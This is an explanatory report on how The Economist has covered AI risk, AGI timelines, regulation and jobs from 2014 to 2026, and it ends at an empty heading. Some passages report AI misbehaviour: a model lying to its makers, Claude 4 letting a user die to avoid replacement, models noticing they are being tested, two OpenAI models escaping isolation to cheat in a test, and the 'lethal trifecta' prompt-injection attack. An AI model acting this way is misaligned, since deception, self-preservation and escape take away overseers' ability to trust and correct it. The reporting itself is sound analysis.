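# The Economist on AI risk, AGI and the economics of AI

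## What The Economist is and who speaks in its AI coverage

The Economist is a London weekly that covers world politics, business, economics, science and technology. It still calls itself a newspaper, though it has had a magazine's format since 1971. James Wilson, a Scottish businessman, founded it in September 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, tariffs that kept foreign grain expensive in Britain. After Parliament repealed them in 1846, the paper went on to apply free-trade principles to almost everything else. Its circulation was 1.225m in September 2025, and about half of its subscribers are in the United States.

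That history left The Economist suspicious of regulation. In the 1840s it opposed laws to regulate railways and factories. Its suspicion has softened a good deal since. It called for a price on carbon emissions in 1987, and in December 2009 it judged that the risk of catastrophic climate change outweighed the cost of insuring against it. People worried about AI now make an argument similar in form. The newspaper has also reversed itself in public, disowning in 2007 its support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

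The Economist publishes almost every article without a byline so that the newspaper has one voice. The editor sets the newspaper's policy. A board of trustees appoints the editor, and the owners cannot remove the editor without the board's consent.

### Which articles speak for the newspaper

A leader is an unsigned editorial that states The Economist's own position, and it is the only format that fully commits the newspaper to a view. A briefing is a long unsigned report that explains a subject. The newspaper stands behind a briefing's facts and framing, but usually makes its recommendation in a leader in the same issue. The American journalist James Fallows complained in 1991 that the editorial line contradicted the news stories it was supposed to highlight.

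A special report is a set of linked articles on one theme, and The Economist does name the staff journalist responsible for it. Tom Standage, for instance, wrote the 2016 report on artificial intelligence. A special report reflects its author's judgment more than a briefing does, and has less authority than a leader. In an interview, the answers are the guest's views, while any unsigned commentary is The Economist's. Staff speak under their own names on podcasts, so these are good evidence of what its journalists think but weaker evidence of the newspaper's position.

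A guest essay is a signed article by an outsider and does not state the newspaper's view. Readers can easily miss this distinction, as with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's essay of 28 April 2023, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (the title under which the Israeli site Ynet reprinted it). Harari argues that culture is made of language, since human rights, gods and money exist because people tell stories about them and write laws. He concludes that a machine that can generate language has access to the system on which everything else runs, without needing a robot army.

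Harari suggests that AI could mass-produce political content, and even scripture for new cults. It could argue online with voters, who cannot persuade a bot, while the bot keeps improving its pitch. It could also form attachments with people. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, lost his job after claiming that the chatbot Lamda was sentient. Harari was struck less by the claim than by Lemoine's willingness to risk a lucrative job for a chatbot. Further ahead, Harari sees the end of the human-dominated part of history, because AI can create new cultural ideas, whereas the printing press could only spread them.

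In the essay, Harari calls for two rules. Companies should have to put powerful AI tools through safety checks before release, as drug companies do with new drugs, and an AI should have to disclose that it is an AI. He thinks authoritarian states would gain from unregulated AI rather than from regulation, because unregulated AI would wreck the public conversation that democracies depend on.

These are Harari's views, not The Economist's. His essay ran in By Invitation, the section for outside contributors, and its headline, "Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation", attributes the claim to him. The section has also carried essays by Claudia Sheinbaum and Xóchitl Gálvez, rivals for the Mexican presidency, so publication there does not imply endorsement. Its contributors also differ on AI. In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, formerly of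 OpenAI's board, argued that AI firms cannot be left to govern themselves. Three months later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Daniel Ek of Spotify complained about European regulation. The newspaper's own view in April 2023 appears in "How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence", a leader published the week before Harari's essay.

One of the sharper replies to Harari came from the economist Pierre Lemieux, who is closer to the newspaper's own free-market tradition. In Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, Lemieux shared the worry that people might be easy to swindle but thought that state control of AI was the greater danger, since governments could turn it on disobedient citizens. He also doubted that artificial minds could advance quickly, a doubt that has aged badly. A reader commenting under the post identified what is probably the weakest point in Harari's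 case. Text was already plentiful and people have limited attention, so a flood of machine-written propaganda may find no audience. Another reader answered that the danger lay in private conversation, where a chatbot could do over months what a human con artist does now. If that is right, Harari's argument about intimacy holds up better than his argument about the volume of propaganda.

### Three terms

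Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, describes a system that can learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a human's, while some heads of AI companies require it to match a Nobel laureate.

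Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because AI could take over AI research and speed it up. They call this recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors free to rebuild would not count.

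### The journalists and their podcasts

Zanny Minton Beddoes, a former IMF economist, has edited The Economist since 2015. She conducts its best-known interviews with AI bosses, and in 2023 she interviewed Henry Kissinger, partly about AI and war. Tom Standage is her deputy. Kenneth Cukier, co-author of *Big Data* and deputy executive editor in the early 2020s, presented Babbage, the science and technology podcast, before Alok Jha. Jha was science and technology editor in January 2024, but the March 2026 credits list him only as Babbage's host. Alex Hern, who came from the Guardian, is the AI writer and had that title in both March and September 2026. The printed articles have no bylines, so the podcasts are the easiest place for an outsider to learn what each journalist thinks.

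In a typical episode of Babbage, Jha talks to a colleague or two and to outside experts. The Economist's *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision for a world with superhuman intelligence*, from January 2024, ran for 45 minutes and combined an interview by Beddoes with discussion by Jha and Ludwig Siegele, then the senior editor for AI initiatives. In March 2024 Jha presented a four-part series on the science behind generative AI, covering its development from the first artificial neurons, loosely modelled on brain cells, to large language models.

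The Economist's *AI catastrophe could be around the corner*, a Babbage episode of March 2026, brought Hern together with Adam Beaumont and Jade Leung, the director and chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The programme notes list two worries, that AI could give malicious people the means to cause destruction and that the models are becoming more capable of deceit. The title is alarming, but the notes leave it as a question ("Is a catastrophe imminent?"). The newspaper's answer is in that month's leader, "AI danger gets real", which the notes link to.

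The Intelligence, the daily news podcast, released *The end of the world is AI?* on 16 September 2026. Hern discussed whether a pause in AI development was possible, and the episode notes list human extinction among the topics. The Economist's sister magazine, 1843, publishes long narrative reporting and is named after the year The Economist was founded.

### Interviews with the heads of AI labs

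Beddoes has asked the same few people much the same questions since 2024, so readers can compare their forecasts with one another and, to some extent, with what has happened since.

The first was Sam Altman, the boss of OpenAI, whom Beddoes interviewed with Satya Nadella of Microsoft at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 17 January 2024. OpenAI's board had sacked Altman and taken him back two months earlier. The Economist (2024) found Altman and Nadella upbeat and mostly in agreement. When Beddoes raised regulation and existential risk, Altman was soothing. He told her that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant, and that when it came the world would "freak out for two weeks" and then go back to its business. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* contrasts this with his earlier, more prophetic manner. Altman also expected progress to be continuous and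 denied that there was any "big red button" to stop AI, a remark Windows Central used in the headline *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no big red button to stop AI*. These remarks give no year for AGI, so they are hard to prove wrong.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were more specific when Beddoes questioned them together in Paris in February 2025 (transcribed in Gee, 2026, *Letters #314/315*). Amodei guessed that a model able to do anything a human can do remotely, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Hassabis put the chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities at 50% by the end of the decade. His test was whether a machine could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, or could invent a game as beautiful as Go rather than just win at it.

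Both were worried. Hassabis named misuse by bad actors and AI systems that slip out of control or have the wrong goals. Amodei said he was caught between building too slowly, which would let authoritarian countries win, and building too fast to be safe. When Beddoes asked whether it would take a disaster to change minds, Amodei said he hoped laboratory evidence could do it instead. As an example, he said that Anthropic had trained a model to have good values, and that the model began to lie to its makers when told the company was secretly evil. He conceded that the case for concern needed evidence about ten times stronger.

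In January 2026 the three met again, in Davos, and Beddoes began by reading the two men their earlier forecasts. Amodei thought his would not be "that far off". Some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote, and he thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He could not say how soon models would close the loop by building better models themselves, because faster coding does not speed up chipmaking or training. Hassabis also kept to his forecast. He argued that coding and mathematics are automated first because a machine can check the answer, whereas a prediction in chemistry may need an experiment. He also thought that coming up with a good question was much harder than answering one.

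Both forecasts had slipped a little. Later in the session Amodei spoke of AI that beats humans at everything in "maybe one to two years", or slightly longer, which moves his window from 2026-27 to 2027-28. Hassabis described his own timeline as five to ten years, which, counted from January 2026, begins after the end of the decade. Beddoes did not question either change. She also did not ask about a test that Amodei had proposed in Paris. He had said that his dates were on track if AI raised the productivity of AI development by 50% or more by the end of 2025, and that he would move towards Hassabis's view if the gain was much smaller. In Davos he told stories about his engineers but gave no figure for the productivity gain.

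She pressed harder on other points. She objected to Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within five years, saying that the studies she had seen, and that The Economist had written about, showed no discernible effect so far. She asked whether models' growing capacity for deception had changed either man's mind about a malign AI. Amodei said he had always taken the risk seriously but rejected the idea that doom was likely. When he said he wished for Hassabis's longer timeline, she told him, "Well, you could just slow down." He replied that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce. It was the best exchange of the session, and it left both men in the odd position of wanting a delay but not being prepared to start one.

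By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research, so the mechanism Amodei described is visibly at work. AI is still some way from doing everything a Nobel laureate can do remotely, but his original window runs to the end of 2027. Hassabis's distinction has held up fairly well. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the great problems in mathematics, which people had already posed and which was in the sort of field he had expected AI to master early.

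Beddoes spoke to Amodei again in March 2026, just after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* describes him as surprisingly chipper, and contrite about a leaked memo in which he had blamed the dispute on his failure to flatter Donald Trump. He told her he would challenge the designation in court.

In July 2026 Beddoes interviewed Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes an AI lab. Musk told her that AI might surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, and said he moved from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. He wanted leading labs, including Chinese ones, to spend a week or two inspecting each other's models before release. Governments would step in only if a company ignored a problem that the others had flagged, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*. The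 Economist's unsigned write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, calls the predictions worth taking seriously, given Musk's power to shape events, but notes that his decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests". The forecast in the title of the accompanying video, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that humans will no longer be in control in ten years, is Musk's, not the newspaper's. Beddoes had also challenged him over falsehoods he had posted on X, and within days he was calling her a "traitor to the west", according to The London Economic's *Toys out the pram!* (2026).

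## Its view of AI risk and regulation, 2014 to 2026

The Economist has seriously discussed the dangers of AI since at least 2014, and has come to see them as much nearer. In 2015 it thought machines with superhuman minds might never be possible, but by July 2026 it expected AI to out-think people soon. Its advice to governments has changed more slowly, from disclosure and inspection towards checking models before release.

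### A remote danger, 2014 to 2022

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue goals that left no room for them. The Economist reviewed the book that August and complained that much of it was speculation built on conjecture. But it said the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter enough to deserve hard thinking, however remote the prospect.

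The Economist set out a fuller position in a leader of May 2015, which asked how to "worry wisely" about AI after warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The newspaper argued that the AI of the day could recognise faces or play a video game but had no general ability to infer, judge or decide. It thought machines with superhuman minds and interests of their own were a very long way off. It also doubted the business case for them, since people want a car that drives itself but not one that chooses where to go. It saw state surveillance and the loss of white-collar jobs as nearer dangers.

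The Economist still thought it prudent to plan, and thought this would be easier than it seemed. People had long been creating autonomous entities with superhuman powers and unaligned interests, such as government bureaucracies, markets and armies, which can do great harm unless laws and regulations govern them. It therefore wanted AI systems to be open to scrutiny, as bureaucracies should be, and to have an off-switch, because designers cannot foresee every circumstance.

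The argument depends mostly on this comparison, which is only partly sound. A society can restrain something it does not fully understand. No regulator can predict the stockmarket, but rules on disclosure and fraud still limit the damage. But armies and ministries consist of people. A soldier can refuse an order, a clerk can leak a memo, and anyone reforming a ministry already knows roughly what its staff want. Nobody understands a neural network in that way. Software can also act much faster than its overseers, and an off-switch works only if somebody notices the trouble in time and no other copies are running. The history is also less comforting than the newspaper suggested, since armies have overthrown many governments.

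The newspaper's expectations of AI dipped before they rose. In 2020 it devoted a Technology Quarterly, one of its special reports, to AI's limits. The law firm Reed Smith concluded from the report, in *AI autumn is coming*, that some of the early enthusiasm was stalling. In a June 2022 briefing, the newspaper described foundation models as turbo-charging progress. Developers train these large models once on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks.

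### The April 2023 leader and the pause letter

The Economist's *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023) revived the 2015 phrase in very different circumstances. ChatGPT had gained 100m users within two months of its release in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in creating the most advanced AI. Musk was among its signatories.

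On existential risk, the newspaper cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Almost half (48%) put it at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero. The newspaper gave several reasons to discount such scenarios, without dismissing them. It argued that they involve a lot of guesswork and a leap from existing technology. Many assume that a rogue AI would have unlimited energy, money and computing power, which people could deny it. It also argued that experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field.

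The science article that accompanied the leader gives the evidence for that last point. Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The median expert put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 (one that fewer than 5,000 people survive) at 3.9%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

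Even the lower figure is not very reassuring. A 0.38% chance of losing 8bn people means an average of about 30m deaths, and in 2009 the newspaper had thought catastrophic climate change worth insuring against. Good forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve, as The Economist reported in a July briefing, *Artificially incautious* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when an AI system would match a top team of human virologists. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster 2034, but when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model, it was already at that level. That error concerned AI's abilities rather than the odds of catastrophe, so it does not show that the experts' 3.9% is right, but it does weaken the case for preferring the forecasters' number.

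The Economist concluded that a pause or heavy regulation would be an over-reaction, and that nobody could enforce a pause. It also pointed out that Musk, who was starting an AI company, would benefit if rivals stopped work. It argued that governments needed to regulate AI, but "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", such as bias, privacy and intellectual property.

The Economist then compared approaches to regulating AI. Britain proposed to apply existing rules without creating a new regulator, and America's approach was similar. The European Union's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk, required stricter monitoring and disclosure for the riskier ones, and banned a few, such as subliminal advertising. Some critics wanted to treat AI like medicines, with a dedicated regulator, strict testing and approval before release. China was doing part of this by requiring security reviews, though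 the newspaper suspected that China's motive was political control.

The verdict was fairly interventionist for a newspaper with The Economist's history. The newspaper thought the light-touch approach was unlikely to be enough and the EU's was closest to right, though it found the EU's categories too elaborate and preferred broad principles. It wanted governments to inspect AI systems and to make companies disclose how they train, run and monitor them. It suggested that a body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, could study safety and watch for existential risk. It said governments might later create a dedicated regulator, and might also seek treaties like those on nuclear weapons "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk".

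That condition was the leader's weak point, because the newspaper did not say what would count as plausible evidence. Such evidence might also be hard to get. In the science article, Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to a group that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, expected that AI models might learn to recognise when someone was testing them.

A longer essay in the same issue was more dismissive of the danger. Its main writer was Ludwig Siegele, according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who summarised it. Siegele accepted that the new models brought dangers but found it hard to imagine that they would give anyone the power to control civilisation, or replace humanity, as "hyperbolic critics" warned.

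The newspaper was just as cautious about regulation that autumn. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. Beforehand, The Economist ran a leader headlined "Governments must not rush into policing AI", reasoning that nobody yet knew what the extreme risks on the summit's agenda looked like. When OpenAI's board sacked Sam Altman two weeks after the summit, the newspaper saw a wider fight between "doomers", who feared that AI could threaten humanity, and "boomers", who wanted to speed it up. The affair undermined the hope that companies could police themselves, because OpenAI's board had the power to remove its boss but could not keep him out.

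### Why worried people keep building

By July 2025 the newspaper had a better account of how things might go wrong. *Artificially incautious* explains why people who are among the most afraid of AI keep building it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of human extinction at 10-20%, and heads of labs privately expressed similar if milder qualms. But each lab believed that the others would carry on if it slowed down, and that most of the benefits would go to whoever got there first, partly because an AI that could do AI research would widen the leader's advantage.

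The briefing found that the labs were better prepared for misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, than for misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from its makers' goals. The labs try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using another AI system to monitor its conversations. Neither safeguard works perfectly, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. A report card from the Future of Life Institute found that only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were making meaningful efforts to assess large-scale risks.

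Misalignment was harder to judge. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 sometimes let its user die when that was the only way to avoid being replaced by an evil version of itself. The briefing added that Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, had criticised Anthropic's paper for drawing overwrought conclusions. If safety measures make a model slower or more expensive, a lab that adopts them may lose to one that does not.

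Companies gain from speed while everyone shares the risk. This is a textbook market failure, and economists usually expect governments to step in. But the briefing made no recommendation, and that week's leader on superintelligence was about its economics. *The economics of superintelligence*, the Economist newsletter that introduced the issue, described everyone as trapped in a race that put speed over safety, but also said that the rise of superintelligence "should provoke wonder".

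The newspaper gave advice more readily on smaller dangers. In September 2025 The Economist (2025) ran a leader called "How to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'". The programmer Simon Willison coined the term for an AI system's combined ability to read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can then use hidden instructions to trick the system into leaking the data. The newspaper also gave space to a calmer view of AI. The Economist's *New normal* introduced an article on a paper arguing that AI might not differ much from earlier technological revolutions.

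### The Pentagon and Mythos, spring 2026

In early 2026 the American government added to the pressure to hurry. Anthropic wanted legal safeguards to stop the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for anything it considered legal. On February 27th Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign firms. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth only $200m, and the company was valued at $380bn. But Hegseth also wanted to bar military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which could drive away customers, suppliers and investors.

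The newspaper's leader on the dispute, "AI danger gets real", appeared in the March 7th issue. According to the summary in *The Economist Abo* (2026), a page from the German magazine seller Presseplus, the leader argued that the row was counterproductive because it fuelled the race and made a catastrophe more likely. The accompanying briefing, *Accelerate like hell* (2026), explains the reasoning more clearly, arguing that if the government can ruin a company for putting limits on its product, only reckless companies will survive.

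The briefing also reported harms, whereas the 2023 leader had mostly described scenarios. Hackers had tricked Claude into helping them steal a huge number of records from the Mexican government. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used it to find and exploit weaknesses in the networks they attacked. Researchers from Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosafety group, had shown that AI could redesign the gene for a toxin so that DNA suppliers' checks would miss it, though they also proposed a fix.

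All of these are cases of misuse or potential misuse. The evidence for loss of control still came mainly from laboratory tests, and it was getting harder to interpret because the output of Anthropic's latest models had started to include remarks that a contrived scenario was probably a test, much as Karnofsky had expected. Meanwhile, Anthropic had weakened its promise not to release potentially dangerous models, and the big AI companies had agreed at a summit in Delhi only to monitor risks.

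The Economist broke with its earlier caution in April, in *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026). On April 7th Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that in the wrong hands it could threaten banks and hospitals. Anthropic gave only about 50 big firms access, so that they could strengthen their defences. America's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was unnerved enough to summon the biggest banks. The newspaper concluded that a laissez-faire approach was no longer "politically tenable or strategically wise".

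The leader sketched a scheme in which vetted users would get the most powerful models first, and industry-led bodies would test and certify them before wide commercial release. The scheme resembled the medicines-style approval that the newspaper had passed over in 2023, except that industry would do the certifying. The Economist did not fully endorse it. The newspaper feared that limited release would entrench the leading labs, leave other firms exposed and invite lobbying of an administration it considered openly corrupt. It also had no answer for open-weight models, which were only months behind. It rejected nationalisation because engineers can change jobs and computing power is a commodity, and it argued that safety would eventually need international co-operation, starting with China.

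By then the newspaper was complaining that governments had months to settle questions that once took decades. Critics who wanted tougher action sooner can fairly point out that it had earlier told governments not to rush. It had voiced concern early, in 2015, and had asked for inspections and compulsory disclosure in 2023, but it was late to treat the matter as urgent.

A deeper version of this objection is about how the newspaper weighs mistakes. In April 2026 it set the chaos that might follow from doing nothing against the "regulatory overkill" that would let China win the race, as if the two errors were about equally bad. Katja Grace thinks this is badly wrong. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the stakes of over-regulating are minuscule beside those of under-regulating, that clumsy rules mostly just slow things down, and that a society which stopped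 AI could start again. Her argument is strong if rules reduce the danger, but weaker if one country's rules merely hand the lead to a less careful developer, a possibility The Economist keeps returning to.

Others object that the alarm serves the labs. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, argues that all sides of the American debate are manufacturing stories about risk to control what counts as safe. The newspaper is somewhat open to this charge. Its March briefing quoted Dario Amodei's complaint, from an essay published that year, that opportunity rather than risk now drives political decisions. It described Amodei's decision to hold back Mythos as wise, and the scheme it sketched built on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing.

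But much of the March evidence came from outside the leading AI labs, and the April leader pointed out that limited release would let the labs set higher prices. Amodei also criticises alarmism, saying in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The charge applies more to the newspaper's choice of remedies than to its account of the danger.

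### From rules to a slowdown, summer and autumn 2026

Over the next few months the leaders took up particular dangers. In May The Economist (2026) ran "The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists". Its briefings had already explained that biology worries people more than nuclear weapons do because an AI might explain how to build a nuclear bomb but cannot supply the plutonium, whereas modified DNA is available by post. In June "Voters are turning on AI" addressed public anger and called on governments to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible.

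A July leader, reprinted in India as Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* (2026), was about countries without a leading lab of their own. It argued that state-backed attempts to catch up with the best models were doomed. According to a caption in the reprint, rules are needed because the newest models can hack critical infrastructure and write recipes for bioweapons. In 2023 The Economist's reasons for regulating were bias, privacy and intellectual property.

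The Economist's cover leader of July 23rd 2026, *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, responded to an interview with Musk by the newspaper's editor. It accepted more of his views than the newspaper would have in 2015, saying that the most advanced models would soon think better than people. It expected AI's abilities to keep shocking people even if Musk's timetable was too short. That week, news broke that two OpenAI models had escaped from supposedly safe isolation onto the open internet to cheat in a test.

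The newspaper rejected Musk's fatalism. If nobody can stop AI from overtaking humanity, there is little point in trying to govern it, and that conclusion would suit a man who wants to build it without oversight. It called Musk's proposal for labs to vet one another's models "flimsy and self-serving", since it would leave humanity's future to a few people like him. The newspaper suspected him of calling AI unstoppable for selfish reasons, just as it had suspected his motives for wanting a pause in 2023. The leader demanded oversight but did not say what form it should take.

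Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, also discussed the 2015 comparison between AI and human institutions in a guest essay that month. He agrees that corporations are a kind of artificial intelligence, and says that people spent two centuries placing controls on them, such as independent boards, courts and disclosure rules. But Musk kept roughly 85% of the votes when SpaceX went public, and only a vote of the share class he controls can remove him. If AI companies are escaping the old controls, the comparison offers little reassurance about AI.

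In August the leading article in The Economist (2026) was "Could AIs become conscious?". A related piece on the newspaper's podcast feed warned that researchers who treat AI models like minds are setting a trap for humanity.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and within days Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to a slowdown, including global competition, the profit motive and resistance from Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for potentially record-breaking stockmarket flotations, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it worked on safety. The labs' proposals depended on their rivals joining in and, to some extent, on government regulation.

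The Economist's September article on the subject ran in Hindustan Times as *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026). In 2023 The Economist had dismissed a pause as an over-reaction and unenforceable. In the headline and standfirst of the September article, it keeps only a version of the second objection. It describes making AI safer as technically feasible, but doubts that the parties can agree to do it, because American labs are at odds with their government and America with China. Published five days later, The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) also expected slowing innovation to be hard, both practically and politically, but called it the right decision.

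## Its view of AI, jobs, growth and investment

The Economist has tested three economic claims about AI that people often conflate: it will destroy jobs, it will make economies grow much faster, and its investors will get their money back. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, an economy can grow quickly while wages stagnate, and Britain's railway manias left the country with a rail network even though they ended in crashes.

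### Jobs, from retraining to taxing owners

In June 2016 The Economist published a special report by Tom Standage, *The return of the machinery question* (2016), named after an 1820s debate about whether machines harmed workers. Its chapter on jobs, which JL (2016) reposted as *Could Automation Actually Create More Jobs Than It Destroys?*, explains how automation can create work. When a machine takes over one task, the product gets cheaper and people buy more, so firms need more workers for the tasks the machine cannot do. In 19th-century America automation cut the labour needed per yard of coarse cloth by 98%, yet the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900.

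That result depended on demand. If a yard of cloth takes a fiftieth of the labour it once did, output must rise about 200-fold for weaving to employ four times as many people. People who owned few clothes might well buy that much more cloth, but demand for tax returns would not grow that much.

The chapter's other main example is bank tellers. Cash machines cut the average number of tellers in an American branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The chapter concludes that total employment went up. But on its figures, 43% more branches with 13 tellers each would employ about 7% fewer tellers. Wladawsky-Berger (2016) cites figures for a longer period, in which the number of American tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, though the population grew faster.

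Standage concluded that AI would not cause mass unemployment but would require people to learn new skills faster. The accompanying leader, *March of the machines* (2016), recommended Denmark's "flexicurity", which lets firms hire and fire easily while the state supports people as they retrain. It argued that a universal basic income would make no sense without strong evidence that AI, unlike earlier technologies, was eroding the demand for labour.

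The newspaper had been gloomier in a January 2014 briefing, *Previous technological innovation has always delivered more long-run employment, not less*. It pointed out that modern welfare sets a minimum for the pay people will accept. If that minimum rises as society gets richer, more people may find work unattractive and firms will have more reason to automate. On this account, many people could end up without jobs even if there was still plenty of work to do.

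In May 2023, after ChatGPT's release, The Economist still argued in *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence* that technology destroys jobs slowly. An inventor automated the telephone exchange in 1892, but the number of American operators kept growing until the mid-20th century, and the job mostly survived until the 1980s. The newspaper expected AI to spread faster than automatic exchanges had, but thought that regulation and unions would slow it enough for new kinds of work to appear. Fourteen of the 20 occupations most exposed to AI were types of teacher, and the newspaper doubted that many governments would dare to replace them.

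In 2025 The Economist checked American employment by occupation and found that the white-collar share had risen slightly over the previous year. The blogger jsr6720 quoted this finding in *AI impact broadly underwhelms* but worried more about the next five years than the next 18 months. Early in 2026 The Economist was still arguing that AI would not wipe out white-collar jobs, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). It also advised managers to keep hiring juniors, partly because young workers take to AI more readily.

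The real change in the newspaper's position came with *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, its leader of May 14th 2026. The leader agreed that the data showed no sign of AI destroying many jobs, but argued that governments would be too late if they waited for conclusive evidence before building a safety-net. Ten years earlier the newspaper had wanted strong evidence before it would consider a basic income. In 2026 it still thought a basic income was a long way off, if it ever came, but no longer thought retraining would be enough.

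The leader gave two main reasons. First, work might stay plentiful but pay badly, and people might eventually become uneconomical to employ, as horses did after the car, leaving most income to the owners of capital. The second reason was political. Perhaps 2m Americans lost their jobs to competition from China between 1999 and 2011, no more than lose their jobs in a typical month, yet this helped to elect Donald Trump. White-collar workers have more political clout than factory workers did.

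It rejected attempts to slow the technology, such as levies on data centres, because it expected AI to bring enormous benefits. It preferred taxes on land, natural resources and profits above a normal return on capital. The tax on profits should not deter ordinary investment, because a firm that earns only a normal return would pay nothing extra. The leader also favoured inheritance taxes, Danish-style help with finding work, and public wage insurance, which replaces part of the income people lose after a layoff. More tentatively, it suggested that America might want some public ownership of AI firms, so that voters could see their share of the gains.

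Most of this makes sense even if AI disappoints. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, also recommends piloting wage insurance because nobody knows which forecast is right. But the package suits moderate disruption better than a jobs apocalypse. The Economist conceded in the leader that if AI did all the work, people would need help surviving rather than adjusting. It also said that countries without AI giants would have to rely on taxes, but didn't explain how they could tax profits that arise mostly in America. Nor does the package address where people would find a sense of purpose if the state replaced their wages, a question The Economist raised in its newsletter.

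A companion article, *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), made the historical case for calm. Since 1300 income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year for long, which has also limited how fast technology could destroy jobs. The article blamed the hardship of the early Industrial Revolution largely on high food prices, caused by war and grain tariffs. The Economist was founded to campaign against those tariffs, so this finding suits it, but respectable economic historians support it too. The usual objection, made in The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI*, is that earlier machines replaced physical work whereas AI replaces mental work, which would make the past 700 years a poor guide to AI's effects.

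The article listed the signs that would prove it wrong: rising productivity with weak wage growth, a jump in profits, and big job losses across many industries. It predicted that any disruption would show up in a recession, when firms must change or fail.

Those job losses had not happened by late 2026. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, or a quarter of 1% of the roughly 2m layoffs a month that the May leader treats as normal.

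Layoff figures leave out people whom firms never hire, however, and the worst news is about them. *The world this wiki*, Osinga's AI-written digest of the newspaper, reports an Economist analysis in which full-time employment among new American graduates in the most exposed fields fell from nearly 70% to 55% for the class of 2025. It also mentions that economists at Google found the decline began before ChatGPT. So the newspaper's older optimism has held up for the workforce as a whole, but looks less secure for people entering it.

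Oddly, some economists have become more worried about AI's effect on jobs while AI bosses have become less so. More than 200 economists and AI figures signed a call in July 2026 for action on AI disruption, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning sceptic, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that 10% job displacement within a decade was likely. But Platformer reports that half of the 16 leading economists in a Wall Street Journal survey expected no net change in jobs, and only five expected a loss. Among the AI bosses, Sam Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, according to Newport, in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*.

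### How growth could explode

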